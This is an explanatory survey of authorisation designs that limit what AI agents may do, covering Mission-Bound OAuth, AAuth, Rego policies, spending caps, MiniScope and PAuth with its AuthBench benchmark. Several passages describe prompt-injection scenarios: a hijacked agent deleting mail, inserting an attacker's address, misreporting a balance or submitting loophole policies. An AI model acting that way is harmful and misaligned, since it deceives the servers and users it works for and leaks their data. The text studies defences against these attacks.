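The description contains few hard limits. Someone has to interpret "around $5,000", and no field makes the airline reject a $6,000 fare. The approved list of websites isn't a hard limit, because the agent may ask for access to others later. The list of approved tools is only a record. Hardt explains that the agent runs its tools locally, where no other party in the protocol can observe them, so the use of an unapproved tool may show up in the log, but the protocol won't prevent it.

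An AAuth mission can also change during the work. For example, if the hotel is full, the agent can submit an update that proposes a similar one nearby. The Person Server may accept the update itself or ask the person. The original text and hash stay the same, but the mission now consists of the original description plus every accepted update, so an auditor has to read them all. AAuth allows an update to broaden the work, whereas McGuinness forbids this and requires a fresh approval for any wider permission.

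Hardt defends the loose wording on the grounds that a fixed rule can't decide whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He leaves mechanical rules to scopes and each website's policies, and uses the mission as a further check. He also argues that earlier attempts to express such judgements in a shared machine-readable language did not scale. Rich Authorization Requests require the client and server to agree on a format for each kind of permission, which becomes unmanageable across thousands of unrelated services. User-Managed Access (UMA), an earlier system for sharing resources across organisations, stalled because the parties could not agree on what permissions meant.

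This history supports Hardt's claim that a universal vocabulary is hard to build, but it doesn't show that Person Servers will make good decisions. He allows a human, an automated system or another AI agent to decide, so two Person Servers may treat the same request differently. The agent making the request also writes the explanation for it, and a hijacked agent could write a convincing one.

In the invoice task, the two approaches can catch different problems. An ERP system that enforces McGuinness's entries will reject a $501 adjustment every time, whatever reason the agent gives, but it will accept a pointless adjustment of $499. A Person Server might detect that the agent has asked to write to payroll when its mission concerns invoices, but it can't reliably enforce the $500 limit unless the ERP system has its own rule. An organisation could reasonably want both kinds of check.

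### Other ways to represent the task

McGuinness takes his model of agent identity from version 02 of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues. In that model, the agent is an ordinary OAuth client, and the token names the user as its subject. The draft refers to an agent's "mission" but, as McGuinness explains, doesn't specify how to turn the mission into permissions, keep a durable record of the user's approval, or keep later tokens within that approval. His Mission is meant to fill these gaps.

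The Agent Authorization Profile, an expired draft, places claims about the task inside the access token, so the resource server can read the task and the permission together. But a claim lasts only as long as its token, so a server still has to keep a record outside the token to connect successive tokens or to stop issuing them when the task ends.

The table compares the main designs and includes the AuthZEN approval profile, where the "task" is a request for access rather than the work itself.

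| Design | Where the task is | Who approves | Does the task have its own lifecycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with Rich Authorization Requests | Nowhere; the entries describe only permissions | The user | No |
| Mission-Bound Authorization | In a record at the authorisation server, with a reference in each token | The user, or someone entitled to approve for the user | Yes |
| AAuth | In a text and a log at the Person Server, with a hash in the tokens | The person, through the Person Server | Yes |
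| Kasselman and colleagues | The draft names a mission but defines no record for it | The user delegates authority to the agent | Left open |
| AuthZEN approval profile | In a request for access, with a handle for checking on it | A person such as the user's manager | Yes, but it follows the request and not the work |

### Does the record belong in OAuth?

McGuinness raises this objection to his own design at the end of his four-part series, *Mission-Bound OAuth*, where he questions whether the Mission model belongs in OAuth at all. The series opens by distinguishing whether a request is permitted right now, which OAuth determines, from whether the delegated work should still be running. An authorisation server can be good at deciding the first without being the natural place to decide the second.

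McGuinness writes in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* that AAuth had seemed to him a better foundation than OAuth for someone starting afresh, but that it didn't specify where lasting authority for a task would be kept. He withdrew that criticism after version 01 of AAuth made the mission part of the protocol.

Deciding which server should hold the record is difficult partly because servers can represent different interests. In the invoice example, the company employs Alice and can run both the ERP system and the authorisation server, so the authorisation server is an obvious place for the record. A holiday in Japan involves an airline and a hotel that may each have their own server, and neither has a special claim to hold the record of the whole trip. Hardt argues that a server that guards a resource should not also represent the person who wants access to it. He sees the mixing of these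 roles as a reason OAuth falls short for agents that work across organisations.

McGuinness gives each Mission exactly one issuing server. A companion draft lets a server in another organisation accept the Mission and issue its own tokens, but it covers only one step, from the issuer to that organisation. If the hotel's agent then called a restaurant's system, there would be no specified way to extend the Mission to that system.

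The practical argument for OAuth is that much of the necessary software already uses it. MCP servers accept OAuth tokens, and a resource server that understands only scopes can still take part, although it won't enforce limits such as the $500 ceiling. McGuinness's basic design for a single organisation also depends only on existing OAuth and token standards. AAuth needs more new infrastructure because agents must sign each request with their own keys and missions require a Person Server. Hardt tries to make adoption easier by letting each party adopt AAuth separately, and a website can wrap an existing OAuth token inside an AAuth one.

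The OAuth version is therefore easier for a company that controls both the agent's permissions and the systems it uses, while AAuth has the better account of who should hold the record when a person's task crosses many unrelated services. McGuinness leaves the choice open, and his planned future work includes a general version of the Mission independent of OAuth.

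## In what terms can limits on an agent's actions be written?

In Alice's invoice task, the agent may post adjustments under $500. Before the ERP system can enforce that limit, someone has to write it in a form that software can check against each request. In OAuth, the options range from a named scope to a structured entry to program code sent with the token. The finer the distinctions a form can express, the harder it is to tell whether one set of limits is stricter than another.

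### The $500 limit in three vocabularies

As a scope, the limit is a single label:

```text
journal-entries.write
```

The amount is no longer specified. The company could create a scope called `journal-entries.write-under-500` and program the ERP system to enforce a $500 ceiling. But a colleague who wants an $800 ceiling would need another scope, and every scope would have to be defined in both systems in advance.

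A structured entry, shown here without its type, keeps the amount in a field of its own:

```json
{
  "actions": ["journal-entries.write"],
  "constraints": {
    "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" }
  },
  "resource": "https://erp.example.com"
}
```

This format comes from version 00 of McGuinness's Mission draft, an individual Internet-Draft dated 6 July 2026. The draft defines five constraints for common use. Besides `max_amount`, they are `resource_issued_after` and `resource_issued_before`, which set a period; `tenant`, which names one client organisation on a shared system; and `recipient_domain`, which restricts recipients to one internet domain. A company can add its own constraints, but other organisations' software won't be able to interpret them.

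The same format can limit which tools an agent may call. The `resource` is then the address of an MCP server, and the `actions` are the names of its tools. McGuinness leaves finer limits on a tool's inputs, such as a range of amounts or a list of permitted recipients, to future work.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, propose putting code inside the entry. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates requests against rules. Their proposal is also an individual Internet-Draft (version 00, June 2026, expiring on 11 December 2026), not an adopted standard. Alice's limit could look like this:

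```rego
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
  input.action == "journal-entries.write"
  input.currency == "USD"
  input.amount < 500
}
```

The code can express "under $500" exactly, which `max_amount` can't. It can also express conditions that the five constraints can't. Liu and colleagues give examples of code that accepts orders only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., or lets users read only what they own.

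However, a Rego rule has no shared definition, as `max_amount` does. The resource server assembles the `input` data, so its developers have to agree with the agent's developers on what each field contains. If the ERP system records reductions as negative numbers, this rule would allow an adjustment of minus $10,000. McGuinness's definition of `max_amount` doesn't mention negative amounts either, but correcting it once would fix the problem for everyone who uses the constraint. With Rego, the author of each policy has to remember to account for negative amounts.

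Code is also hard to approve. Alice can understand a $500 ceiling on a consent screen, but she probably can't check a program. Liu and colleagues therefore place ordinary `actions` and `locations` fields beside the code as a rough upper bound. They write that the authorisation server can decide from these fields without parsing any Rego. But their validation rules require the server to check the code's syntax and reject dangerous operations, such as calls to outside websites.

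The agent proposes the code, and Liu and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could submit a policy that looks strict but contains a loophole, or one that takes so long to evaluate that it ties up the server. They require time limits and an isolated environment for running policies. They also recommend at most 4 KB of code in a token, because many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers in total. A token can carry a reference to a longer policy instead.

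A token may contain both a scope and a policy. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, individual draft, version 00, 6 July 2026, expires 7 January 2027) describes the scope as an outer boundary with the policy inside it, but also gives the policy precedence when both are present. These two rules conflict if the policy allows something outside the scope. McGuinness's design avoids the conflict by making the structured entries authoritative and forbidding the server to issue a scope that goes beyond them.

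### The subset rule

An agent often needs less authority for one step than for the whole task. It might ask for a token that can only read invoices, and the authorisation server then has to check that the new entry stays within what Alice approved. OAuth has no general way to compare two permission entries, so McGuinness defines one for his own type. A requested entry A is a subset of an approved entry B if it meets all of these conditions:

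1. **Resource:** A's resources fall within B's. By default, the two addresses must be identical. If B is marked `prefix`, A may have the same address or one beneath it, so `/invoices/2026` falls within `/invoices` but `/invoices-old` does not. If A is marked `prefix` and B isn't, A fails.
2. **Actions:** Every action in A falls within some action in B. It can be the same action or belong to a family in B. The family `invoices.*` covers every action whose name continues after `invoices.`, including narrower families such as `invoices.q3.*`. A family never falls within a single action.
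3. **Constraints:** Every constraint in B also appears in A, with a value that is no broader. A may add constraints but may not drop any.

The server must refuse to issue an entry that isn't a subset of at least one entry in the Authority Set, the list of permissions Alice approved. Suppose her approved entry for invoices allowed `invoices.*` instead of only `invoices.read`.

| Request | Result | Reason |
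|---|---|---|
| `invoices.read` on the ERP system, with the approved dates | Passes | The action belongs to the approved family, and nothing else has changed |
| `journal-entries.write` on the ERP system, without `max_amount` | Fails | The rule treats a missing constraint as the broadest possible value |
| `invoices.read` on `https://payroll.example.com` | Fails | No approved entry covers that resource |

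Lowering the ceiling to $200 would pass. Changing it to 400 euros would fail whatever the exchange rate, because McGuinness defines no currency conversion.

The rule works because every shared constraint comes with its own method of comparison, which program code lacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two Rego policies in this way is undecidable in general, which means that no program can give the right answer for every pair. When an agent exchanges one token for another with a new policy, they recommend checking that the new policy doesn't appear to allow more than the old one. They let the server use `actions` and `locations` as an approximation. A policy that raised Alice's ceiling to $5,000 could leave both fields unchanged, so a server that relied on them would miss the change.

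McGuinness is stricter. An Authority Set may contain code, for example in the policy language Cedar. If the authorisation server has no comparison rule for that type of entry, it may send the entry only to the resource server that Alice approved, unchanged, and may never pass it to another agent. This makes code less useful for tasks with many helpers. The approximate check can miss the number that matters in a spending limit, so the restriction seems justified there.

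### Limits for objects that nobody can list in advance

Suppose Alice asks the agent to reconcile one customer's ledger. She can't list the invoices involved, because she doesn't know all of them and some may not have arrived yet. Permission to read every invoice in the system would be enough for the task, but it would also let the agent read every other customer's invoices.

McGuinness recommends limiting such a task by *invariants*, conditions that must hold for every object the agent touches. For a ledger, these could be the customer, the tenant, a period and a ceiling on amounts, with read-only access except for named actions. The reading permission, again without its type, might look like this:

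```json
{
  "resource": "https://erp.example.com",
  "actions": ["invoices.read"],
  "constraints": {
    "customer": "cust_4471",
    "resource_issued_before": "2026-09-30T23:59:59Z",
    "tenant": "example-corp",
    "resource_issued_after": "2026-07-01T00:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

When the agent requests an invoice, the ERP system checks the invoice's customer and date against the entry. If an invoice dated 28 September reaches the system in November, the agent can therefore read it without a new approval. A list of permitted invoices drawn up in October would have missed it. Permission to post adjustments belongs in a separate entry with the $500 ceiling, because an entry's constraints apply to every action in it.

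The customer is the most important limit here, but it isn't one of the five shared constraints. The company would have to define the `customer` key itself and have its ERP system programmed to interpret it. The limits also depend on the company's data being accurate. If a clerk files another customer's invoice under `cust_4471`, the agent can read that invoice too.

### Who enforces each limit?

Writing a limit into a token achieves nothing unless some system checks it. The responsibility falls on different parties:

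| Limit | Who enforces it | What happens if that party can't |
|---|---|---|
| Resource and actions | A resource server that reads structured entries | A server that reads only scopes enforces the broad scope |
| Amount, period, tenant and other constraints | A resource server that understands each constraint | It must refuse the request, but a server that reads only scopes never checks them |
| Rego policy | A resource server with a policy engine | It denies the request |
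| Number of times the task can obtain tokens | The authorisation server that holds the Mission | This server is always involved, but it can't count tokens that another organisation issues |

McGuinness requires a resource server to refuse a request if the relevant entry contains a constraint that the server doesn't recognise or can't enforce. Each constraint narrows the permission, so ignoring one would give the agent more authority than Alice approved. If the ERP system didn't recognise `customer`, it would have to reject every request under that entry, including legitimate ones. McGuinness therefore advises authorisation servers to send each resource server only constraints it is known to support. This keeps the agent working, but the limits may then be only as precise as the oldest system allows.

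Liu and colleagues apply the same principle to code. The server denies the action if the policy returns false, returns no defined result, or can't run because the policy engine is down.

The duty to refuse unknown constraints doesn't help with an older server that reads only scopes. Servers normally ignore token fields they don't recognise. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* (2026) relies on this rule to let companies add Mission data without changing every system at once. An older ERP system would read `journal-entries.write`, skip the structured entry and accept an adjustment of $50,000. Tokens with limits like Alice's therefore have to go to a server that reads the structured entries, or through separate software that checks the action first.

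Under Liu and colleagues' proposal, a server that refuses a request can also return a list of the constraints it requires, such as a maximum amount, and indicate whether the user must approve. The agent can then ask for new authorisation, choose a less powerful action or ask a person to widen its limits. For minor violations, Liu and colleagues prefer the less powerful action, which avoids repeated requests to the authorisation server. They also warn that a malicious server could use these responses to get an agent to request excessive permissions.

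### Limits on totals and counts

A hundred adjustments of $499 would each stay within Alice's ceiling but total $49,900. The ERP system can check a single amount using only the request and the token. To enforce a total, it also needs a record of what the agent has already posted, which the token doesn't contain.

McGuinness's core draft sets no limits on totals because he wants each limit in it to have a named party that enforces it, and none of those parties keeps a running total of the agent's actions. The authorisation server counts only how often it issues tokens. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* points out that an agent can therefore exceed a budget through many small calls without exceeding the limit on tokens issued. McGuinness puts caps on spending, calls and duration, and the metering needed to enforce them, in an experimental companion draft.

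*Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions*, an earlier piece from June 2026, gives an idea of what such limits could look like:

- `max_budget` caps total spending under a Mission.
- `max_calls` caps the number of calls or token issuances of a specified kind.
- `max_duration` caps how long the agent may carry out consequential actions, separately from the Mission's expiry date.

All three need one authoritative place to keep the count. Suppose $100 remains and two copies of an agent each try to spend $80 at the same time. If both checks read the balance before either payment is recorded, both payments go through and together the copies spend $160. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* avoids this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single operation. The first request leaves $20, so the second fails.

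Schrock's individual draft *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (version 06, September 2026, expiring on 13 March 2027) sets out the procedure in more detail. The system reserves part of the budget, performs the action and then settles the reservation. If the connection fails and nobody can tell whether a payment went through, the money stays charged to the budget. This may use up part of the budget on a payment that never happened, but releasing the money would risk paying twice.

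Schrock's guarantee holds only if every system that can spend the budget uses the same shared record. Two organisations with separate records could each approve spending the same last $100, so Schrock allows them to claim a limit for each system but not an overall one. A traveller whose flight agent and hotel agent belong to different companies would need both agents to use one record.

A service's own rate limit can't replace such a budget. *The Budget HTTP Authentication Scheme and 427 Budget Required Status Code* (McGraw, individual draft, version 01, 10 June 2026, since revised) distinguishes the quota a service offers from the amount a principal has authorised the agent to consume. For example, an airline might accept a hundred bookings an hour from an agent whose principal wanted only one.

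A limit also needs a rule for what happens when the counter fails. Zuplo's *Budgets and Costs*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, describes a default in which requests continue without a budget check when the metering service is unavailable, even if the application has already spent its budget. Customers can choose to have requests refused instead. The default keeps applications running, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that makes payments.

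### Why these limits can't keep secrets out of documents

Suppose Alice wants an agent to read confidential contracts and write to a shared project report, but not to copy confidential terms into the report. McGuinness's entries can't express this limit. When the agent updates the report, the document server receives a request for a permitted action on a permitted resource. Nothing in the request shows that one paragraph came from a contract.

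The `recipient_domain` constraint can stop the agent from emailing the contract terms outside the company, but not from putting them in a report that too many employees can read. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* also proposes `data_classification`, which could bar the agent from confidential files. This would protect the contracts but also prevent the agent from using them.

A Rego policy can test any information that the document server supplies, but that server usually doesn't know what the agent has read elsewhere. Searching the new text for passages from the contracts would catch direct copying but could miss rephrased passages, which a language model can easily produce.

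Limiting the order of actions would help with some tasks. Schrock (2026), a separate individual draft (August 2026, expiring on 4 February 2027), describes a signed graph of permitted steps. Software checks the graph to decide whether the agent may take a step now. Such a graph could let the agent finish the report and then open the contracts, but block any writing after that. The graph wouldn't help if the report had to summarise the contracts' public terms, because the agent would need to read them first.

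Enforcing Alice's limit would require *information-flow control*, which labels data as confidential when the agent reads it, keeps the label on anything the agent produces from that data, and checks the label before each write. McGuinness leaves this to a separate layer that his draft doesn't define. He expects that checking every action would reduce such leaks but not eliminate them.

Until such a layer exists, it is safer not to give one agent all the permissions that a leak requires. McGuinness considers prompt injection dangerous when the same agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Alice could have one agent summarise the contracts without permission to write to the report, then review the summary herself before a second agent adds it.

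## How is a plain-language request turned into limits?

Alice tells an agent to summarise the week's customer complaints and send the report to the sales team. She doesn't write permission entries, so something has to work out which mailbox, documents and recipients her request covers. Surapani and colleagues use the term *authorization envelope* for a record that lists the operations, objects, recipients, period and depth of delegation that a task permits, and that software can check. They think the unsolved problem is translating the request into an envelope, rather than the format of the token.

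The permissions for a task depend on the agent's plan as well as the user's goal, so the user's request may not be enough to set them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent preparing a report, which can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service. Either route produces the report, but the second discloses the records to another party.

Researchers can avoid translating a request into limits by writing the limits themselves. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests task-limited tokens using a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each task, and does not try to infer that list from the user's instructions. This kind of test can show how well a service enforces limits, but not whether software could derive them from the request.

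### Matching the task to existing scopes

The least disruptive approach keeps a service's existing scopes and picks the ones a task needs. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) has the authorisation server pick them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to list a company's cloud search services. The agent requests `search-service-list` and `subscription-list`, but it doesn't need the second. An ordinary server doesn't receive the user's request, so it grants both scopes if its rules allow the agent to hold them.

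Their design puts a trusted proxy between the user and the agent:

1. The proxy stores the user's original request and passes it to the agent with a request ID.
2. The agent chooses its tools and sends a request for scopes back through the proxy, with the same ID.
3. The proxy attaches the original text and forwards everything to the authorisation server.
4. The server compares each scope with the text and issues a token for those that fit.

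The agent can't alter the text that the server uses for the comparison. But the design depends heavily on the proxy, and El Helou and colleagues leave open how the proxy and the agent establish trust.

They tested two ways of making the comparison, both using the language model GPT-4o. In the *similarity matcher*, GPT-4o writes a description of an ideal tool for the task. A second model converts this description and those of the real tools into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The matcher accepts a request if the agent asked for the closest real tool and the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the *reasoning matcher*, GPT-4o judges whether a requested tool suits the task, one tool at a time.

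No existing dataset contained both appropriate and inappropriate requests, so they built one called ASTRA. It draws on 352 tools from 12 public MCP servers. GPT-4o wrote 1,056 tasks that need one tool, and the same number for two and for three, with instructions to make the need for each tool indirect. The test then paired the correct tools with an equal number of incorrect ones, mostly from the same MCP server. The reasoning matcher did well on the simplest tasks and much worse on the others:

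| Tools needed | Accuracy | Precision (share of approved requests that were appropriate) | Recall (share of appropriate requests that it approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Two | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Three | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The similarity matcher had a recall of only 0.55 even on tasks that need one tool, and it can't handle tasks that need several.

A three-tool task needs all three approvals, so at a recall of 0.57, only about 19% of such tasks would get every tool if the decisions were independent (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57). El Helou and colleagues' analysis of the cumulative effect put the rate of *under-scoping*, which means withholding permissions that the task needs, at 0.78. The matcher also made the dangerous error of approving inappropriate requests. Its precision and recall imply that it approved about 7% of them for one-tool tasks and about 13% for three-tool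 tasks. The incorrect tools were chosen at random, so an attacker who picked a plausible one might succeed more often.

The wording of the task made a large difference to recall. On Toucan, a public dataset, recall for three-tool tasks was 0.86. El Helou and colleagues attribute the higher recall to Toucan's more explicit tasks, which often read like a list of actions. People who write out every step can therefore expect better matches, but much of the reason for using an agent is to avoid that work.

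GPT-4o is also an old model, and specialised models may do better. *CAPMAS* (2026) trains a small text encoder on ASTRA and another dataset, and reports that it retrieved the full set of permissions for about 91% of requests in 17 milliseconds, while selecting at most 10 of 3,176 tools. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the encoder was trained on descriptions of the tools it would choose from, whereas El Helou and colleagues kept their test tools separate. A selection of ten tools may also include several that the task doesn't need.

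Even a perfect matcher can't make a scope narrower than the service defined it. For Alice's $100 payment to Bob, the correct match is still a general permission to make transfers.

### MiniScope: the fewest permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan instead of the user's words. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope calculates, without using a language model, the smallest set of scopes that covers them.

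MiniScope first arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, using public documentation that lists the methods each scope permits. One scope goes above another if it permits all of the other's methods and more. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly`, but it permits fewer methods.

Choosing scopes is complicated because several scopes may permit the same method, as is the case for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Taking the narrowest scope for each call can give the agent more access than necessary. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope P permits the first call and one other method, scope Q permits the second call and two others, and scope R permits both calls and two others. The narrowest choices are P and Q, which together permit five methods, while R alone would cover both calls and permit only four.

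MiniScope avoids this by treating the choice as an *integer linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem. In simplified form, it solves:

```text
minimise    sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v
subject to  for each planned call, the sum of x(v) over
            the scopes v that permit it is at least 1
where       x(v) = 1 if scope v is selected, otherwise 0
```

MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope marks them as selected by fixing their values at 1, then finds the additional scopes needed with the lowest total weight.

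The result is minimal only by this measure, which is crude. A scope with a single method that deletes mail would score lower than one with ten methods that only read it. The measure also ignores how much data a scope covers, so MiniScope scores `events.public.readonly`, which is limited to public events, higher than `events.readonly`. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure and leave the best choice to other research.

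MiniScope then enforces the result during a session, meaning one conversation between the user and the agent:

1. The agent registers and receives a session token. It never receives the user's real credentials.
2. It submits its plan. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them always, once or for this session, or refuse.
3. The agent attaches the session token to each call. MiniScope intercepts the call, checks it against the granted scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the user's real credentials.
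4. When the session ends, MiniScope discards the permissions granted during it, except those that the user chose to allow always.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope calculates that the new plan needs full access to Gmail and asks the user to approve that access. The user can see that something is wrong and refuse.

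MiniScope does not provide this guarantee if an attack stays within the granted scopes. Once the agent has permission to send email for the session, a hidden instruction could change the recipient without triggering a new request. A session can also contain several tasks, so a permission granted for the first may still be available during the last.

Another weakness is that the untrusted agent writes the plan. MiniScope finds the least authority that plan needs, which may exceed what the user's request needs. If the agent plans to search a whole mailbox when one message would do, the calculated permissions will cover the whole search. The user's answer is the only check that the permissions fit the original request.

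Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, each with between 32 and 247 methods. They report an added delay of 1–6% in their abstract and 1–7% in their introduction. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the optimal set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%, at an estimated extra cost of $0.063 per request. This comparison favours MiniScope because its own measure defines the optimal set. More practically, the solver also found that six real connectors had more permissions than they needed.

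In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the simulated user's habits. The simulation can't show how carefully real people would answer those requests.

### Why PAuth limits operations instead of operators

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that choosing the right scopes is not enough because a scope permits an *operator*, such as `transfer`, while a user's task usually implies specific *operations*. An operation includes both the operator and its operands, such as $100 and Bob.

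Sharma and colleagues don't think narrower scopes can close this gap. It would take many scopes, and some amounts don't exist yet when the user gives the instruction. For example, nobody can write a scope for "a quarter of my Citi balance" until Citi has supplied the balance. Rich Authorization Requests also need every value at approval, so they argue that a task with many steps would need many approvals.

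This objection is less convincing against a ceiling such as the $500 limit in Alice's invoice task, which covers many calls with one approval. Sharma and colleagues would class a general spending cap as access control, not authorisation, because a $500 cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499 when the user has said to pay $100. They are right about that payment, but Alice wants the agent to work out each adjustment itself, so a ceiling may be the most precise limit she can give.

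Their alternative is PAuth, short for Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization. The user submits a task, and each server accepts only the calls that the task implies. In their main example, Alice writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". The balance is what she owes on a credit card, so the payment goes to Citi. It works like this:

1. Alice signs the text, so the agent can't change it, and Citi and Chase both receive a copy.
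2. Each server independently works out the calls it should receive. PAuth calls such a specification a *natural-language slice*. Chase's slice is:

```text
Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID) / 4)
```

3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an *envelope*, a signed record that pairs the value with the expression that produced it, here `Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)`.
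4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, and compares the result and the recipient with the request. Both match, so it pays.
5. If the agent asks for $101 instead, or sends the $100 to anyone else, the request doesn't match. Chase then asks Alice whether she wants that particular payment.

Chase needs the envelope because it can't rely on the agent to report the balance honestly. Without Citi's signature, a hijacked agent could claim that the balance was $4,000 and request $1,000. Similarly, if Alice had added the condition "if it is over $1,000", Chase would check the signed balance against that figure before accepting the payment.

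A language model is used only in the second step, where it translates the task into a small subset of Python that allows tool calls, simple conditions, arithmetic and a few list functions. Ordinary software checks the code against a fixed grammar. If the code fails, the model gets two more attempts. If those also fail, the server authorises nothing for the task. Once the code passes, other software removes everything that doesn't affect the server's own calls and converts the rest into rules. The server never runs the code, and its model has no access to outside data, such as web pages, that could contain hidden instructions.

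### AuthBench

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a benchmark of 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls. Four of its five suites come from AgentDojo, a framework for testing attacks on agents. They added the fifth, a shopping suite, to test tasks that involve both a shop and a bank.

| Suite | Legitimate tasks | Adversarial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 52 |
| Slack | 19 | 73 |
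| Workspace | 40 | 205 |
| Travel | 20 | 200 |
| Shopping | 5 | 104 |

For each task, the researchers replayed the correct sequence of calls and then issued adversarial calls that departed from it, instead of using live attacks. Some calls changed an important value such as the amount or recipient, some used a tool that the task didn't need, and others tried to skip a condition such as a budget check.

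PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without asking the user and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, meaning that the server would ask the user about them rather than refuse outright. The results were the same in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, an agent program where each suite ran as a separate MCP server. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, so approving one description replaced several separate decisions. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server must pay for its own.

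PAuth's perfect score on legitimate tasks depends on edits to the tasks' wording. Many AgentDojo tasks leave out details or refer the agent to a file, and Sharma and colleagues rewrote these to include the missing values. With the original wording, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user. For example, one original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack. The edited version gave the colleague's name and address and specified the `general` and `random` channels.

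### Does PAuth work outside the benchmark?

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous because they treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Even a clear instruction to send Bob $100 produces an overly broad OAuth permission, so clarifying an instruction wouldn't narrow the permission. They suggest that an agent could restate the task and ask for confirmation, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

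The two problems are separate, but PAuth depends on clear wording more than OAuth does because the text determines the rules. Ambiguity can also come from data the user hasn't seen. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The published slice takes the first recent incoming payment of exactly 10.00. If two friends had each sent that amount, the slice would select whichever payment the bank listed first. An agent that made the same choice could repay the wrong friend without a prompt, and careful review of the instruction wouldn't reveal the problem.

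Some tasks can't be specified fully in advance because the agent has to use judgement. When a language model must produce a value, PAuth represents it with a placeholder that never matches, so the server always asks the user. This would affect Alice's complaints report, since the text of the email doesn't exist until the model has written it. It would also affect adjustments to her invoices if the agent has to decide the amounts. PAuth therefore suits payments and bookings better than writing or analysis.

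Servers must also be able to run a language model. Sharma and colleagues point out that hosting companies such as Cloudflare and Wix have adopted NLWeb, a Microsoft project for adding natural-language features to websites. If a website doesn't adopt PAuth, an organisation could run a trusted proxy that checks calls and converts those it accepts into ordinary OAuth requests. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens, so the protection would depend on its integrity.

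Sending the task to servers also reduces the user's privacy. Sharma and colleagues reply that a server can't check a call against a task it hasn't received, and that servers receive data from one another only when a check requires it. But their implementation sends the task text to every connected server, so a shop or chat service could receive instructions that concern only the user's bank.

The next assumption is that each server translates the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main results and tried three other models on parts of AuthBench. All four produced correct code for every task they attempted, and two of the researchers also inspected the slices by hand. Sharma and colleagues argue that any errors would mostly be safe, because a wrong rule would usually block a legitimate call and prompt the user. It would allow an attack only if it happened to match the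 attacker's amount and recipient.

The argument works for random errors but not when the server and the agent misread a task in the same way, which is plausible if both use similar models, as in the refund example. One of the published slices also looks questionable. The user has moved house and wants a standing order for rent changed to a new landlord, but the slice searches for a payment that already goes to the new landlord. If the standing order still named the old landlord, as one would expect, this rule would reject the update. Sharma and colleagues report that the task passed, so the benchmark's data may explain the difference. The code still shows that a translation can easily look reasonable but not do what the user meant.

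PAuth also relies on users to review each task carefully before they submit it. Sharma and colleagues consider one review better than repeated prompts, which people tend to approve without reading. But the review becomes harder when the agent helps write the task. Suppose Alice asks the agent to email the third address in her contacts file. To avoid a prompt later, the agent can look up the address and highlight it in the task text for her to confirm. A hijacked agent could insert an attacker's address, and the protection would then depend on Alice noticing it.

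AuthBench doesn't measure whether people notice such changes, because no users took part. It also doesn't show how PAuth performs on unedited requests to real services or against attackers who adapt to its rules. The three kinds of adversarial call don't include an exact repeat of a correct one, such as a second $100 payment to Citi, which would be an important test. Sharma and colleagues write that PAuth leaves no permission behind after a task, but the runtime check they describe accepts any call that matches a rule and has no step to retire the rule after use. They leave replay from another session to the server's own protections.

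### Narrowing a proposal or generating permissions

In PAuth, every server interprets the task afresh. McGuinness's Mission draft lets the authorisation server either narrow concrete permissions that the agent proposes or generate permissions from the free text of the request. The draft is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard (version 00, dated 6 July 2026 and expiring on 7 January 2027).

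For products from different vendors that have to work together, McGuinness recommends narrowing, in which the server starts from the agent's `proposed_authority` and may issue only entries that pass the subset rule. A server must produce the same result from the same Intent and policy version, so an auditor can repeat the derivation and detect a discrepancy. Another organisation's server can also check that the resulting entries fall within the proposal.

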